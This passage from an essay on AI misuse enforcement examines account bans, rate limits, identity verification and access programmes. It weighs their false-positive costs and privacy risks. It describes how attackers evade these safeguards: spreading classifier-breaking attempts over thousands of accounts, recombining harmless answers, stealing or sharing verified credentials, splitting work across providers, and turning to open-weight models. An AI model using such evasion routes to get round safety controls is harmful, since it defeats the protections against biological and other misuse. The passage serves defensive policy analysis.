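(1/0.014 − 1) / 3 ≈ 23.5 accounts.

If an account costs $20, two dozen cost less than $500, which would stop very few serious attackers. Getting identity documents for that many people, and faces that match them, is much harder.

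But the same rule would punish innocent people. Suppose an ordinary user sends 500 requests a month and a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of them, or 0.25 on average. The chance of three or more wrong blocks in a month is

1 − e^(−0.25) × (1 + 0.25 + 0.25²/2) ≈ 0.002,

so the provider would ban about 2,200 of every million such users each month. A virologist with 5% of requests blocked would expect 25 blocks a month and would almost certainly lose the account. A provider that wants strict bans therefore needs staff to review them, or different rules for verified specialists.

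Rate limits slow down an attacker who needs many attempts. At 100 requests a day, one account would take more than five years to make the 198,000 attempts that testers made on Anthropic's redesigned classifiers, but a thousand accounts would take two days. A thousand is realistic, because Anthropic says that companies that copy a model's abilities by training on its answers often use thousands of fake accounts. Rate limits do much less against recombination, which may take only a dozen ordinary questions. They also hinder legitimate customers who run large automated workloads.

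Payment adds a cost and leaves a record, but it excludes people who can't pay or have no suitable card. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to have a paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key, and it doesn't offer the programme in every region. A user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

Identity checks carry the most risk because they let the provider connect a person's name to everything they ask. A leak could expose a patient's medical worries or a company's unpublished research. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and auditing tools that protect users' identities. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards keeps business customers' data on their own cloud systems, and by default their own staff carry out any human review. This protects trade secrets but presumably makes a project spread across several customers harder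 to notice.

Access programmes can also have administrative problems. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It apologised but didn't guarantee that they would regain access. Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than the expected two weeks because of high demand.

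### Bans in practice

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report shows how much enforcement depends on information about accounts. Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts of concern in 30 days of activity, according to KEYT, but couldn't establish that anyone intended harm. Common Dreams, citing NBC News, reports that in all five biology cases Anthropic described, it suspected that the researchers had ties to a government or military in a country it doesn't serve, had deliberately hidden who or where they were, or both.

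Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* describes one request for help with a grant application to alter the chikungunya virus. The application appeared to be for civilian researchers, although the work was to take place at a military facility. The request came through a platform that routed its traffic through the United States and used unofficial resellers. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed government authorities, but the same people repeatedly tried to return through services that retain no data.

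Such evidence can show what a question's wording hides, but it can also mislead. The researcher who asked about bird flu used a random username and a private email service, and connected through a rented server. Many people do the same to protect their privacy. A provider that treats concealment as suspicious pressures them to identify themselves, even if they ask nothing unusual.

### Credentials in the wrong hands

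An attacker may steal a verified account instead of creating one. OpenAI requires a security key holding a login credential that nobody can copy to another device, so a stolen password is not enough. Anthropic requires software keys used by members of Defense Access to expire within seven days, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen key. From December 15, 2026, it will not allow these members to use software keys.

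They don't stop a member from willingly sharing access. A verified researcher can ask a question for a friend and pass on the answer, and the log will show an approved person doing plausible work. Both companies prohibit supplying outsiders without permission. Anthropic will approve a security firm that uses Claude for its clients, but the clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Such rules are far easier to enforce against a reseller with heavy traffic than against two friends.

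Vetted insiders are a harder problem because a biosafety certificate is evidence that someone can handle a pathogen safely, which a malicious expert can also do. KEYT reports that the people in Anthropic's case studies were working scientists, so some might well have passed a qualifications check. Insiders may also have laboratory skills that novices lack, so they could gain more from each answer.

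Wybitul argues that identity checks deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators. The checks should deter people with careers to lose, but they would have done little to deter Matthew Livelsberger, who killed himself as he carried out his attack, or someone whose own government had ordered the project. Seat limits and background checks reduce the number of insiders who could do harm, and if logs are retained, the provider may notice when a user's questions no longer fit their stated work. Zero-retention exemptions weaken that last protection at the organisations that have them.

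### Several providers and open models

Even a provider that identified every one of its users would not know what they asked its competitors. The Irish Times reports that University of Cambridge researchers found Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, in some cases for weapons engineering. The newspaper doesn't report that they split one project between services to avoid detection. But someone could do so under their real name by getting each piece from a different company, and no company's log would contain all the pieces.

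Companies can respond by sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists an information-sharing agreement from March 2025, an update on the sharing of threats and vulnerabilities from February 2026, and a paper on incident reporting from May 2026. Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that Anthropic shared the findings of its misuse report with governments and industry partners. By contrast, The Decoder writes that OpenAI suspended the accounts of users who had asked ChatGPT about weapons and poisons but reported none of them to the authorities, which the law didn't require it to do.

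Sharing information between companies works best against people whom one company has already caught. A company could warn others about a banned group's payment details or a new jailbreak so that they would not have to discover it themselves. Somebody who recombines harmless answers may never trigger a ban, so there would be nothing to report. To find that person, companies would have to compare the ordinary questions of users whom none of them suspected, which would be far more intrusive than exchanging lists of banned accounts. A mistaken suspicion at one company could also lock an innocent researcher out of all of them.

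None of these controls apply to models with public weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model without an account, a log or a limit on attempts, and no company can ban them from using it.

Verified access can therefore protect only what the restricted models offer beyond the best open ones. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 added nothing measurable for an attacker who already had Qwen3-235B, so asking its users for identification would have achieved little on those questions. The case for verification is much stronger for abilities that only the newest models have, such as finding flaws that other models miss. As open models catch up, a provider can drop the checks that no longer protect anything, which would restore some privacy to its users.
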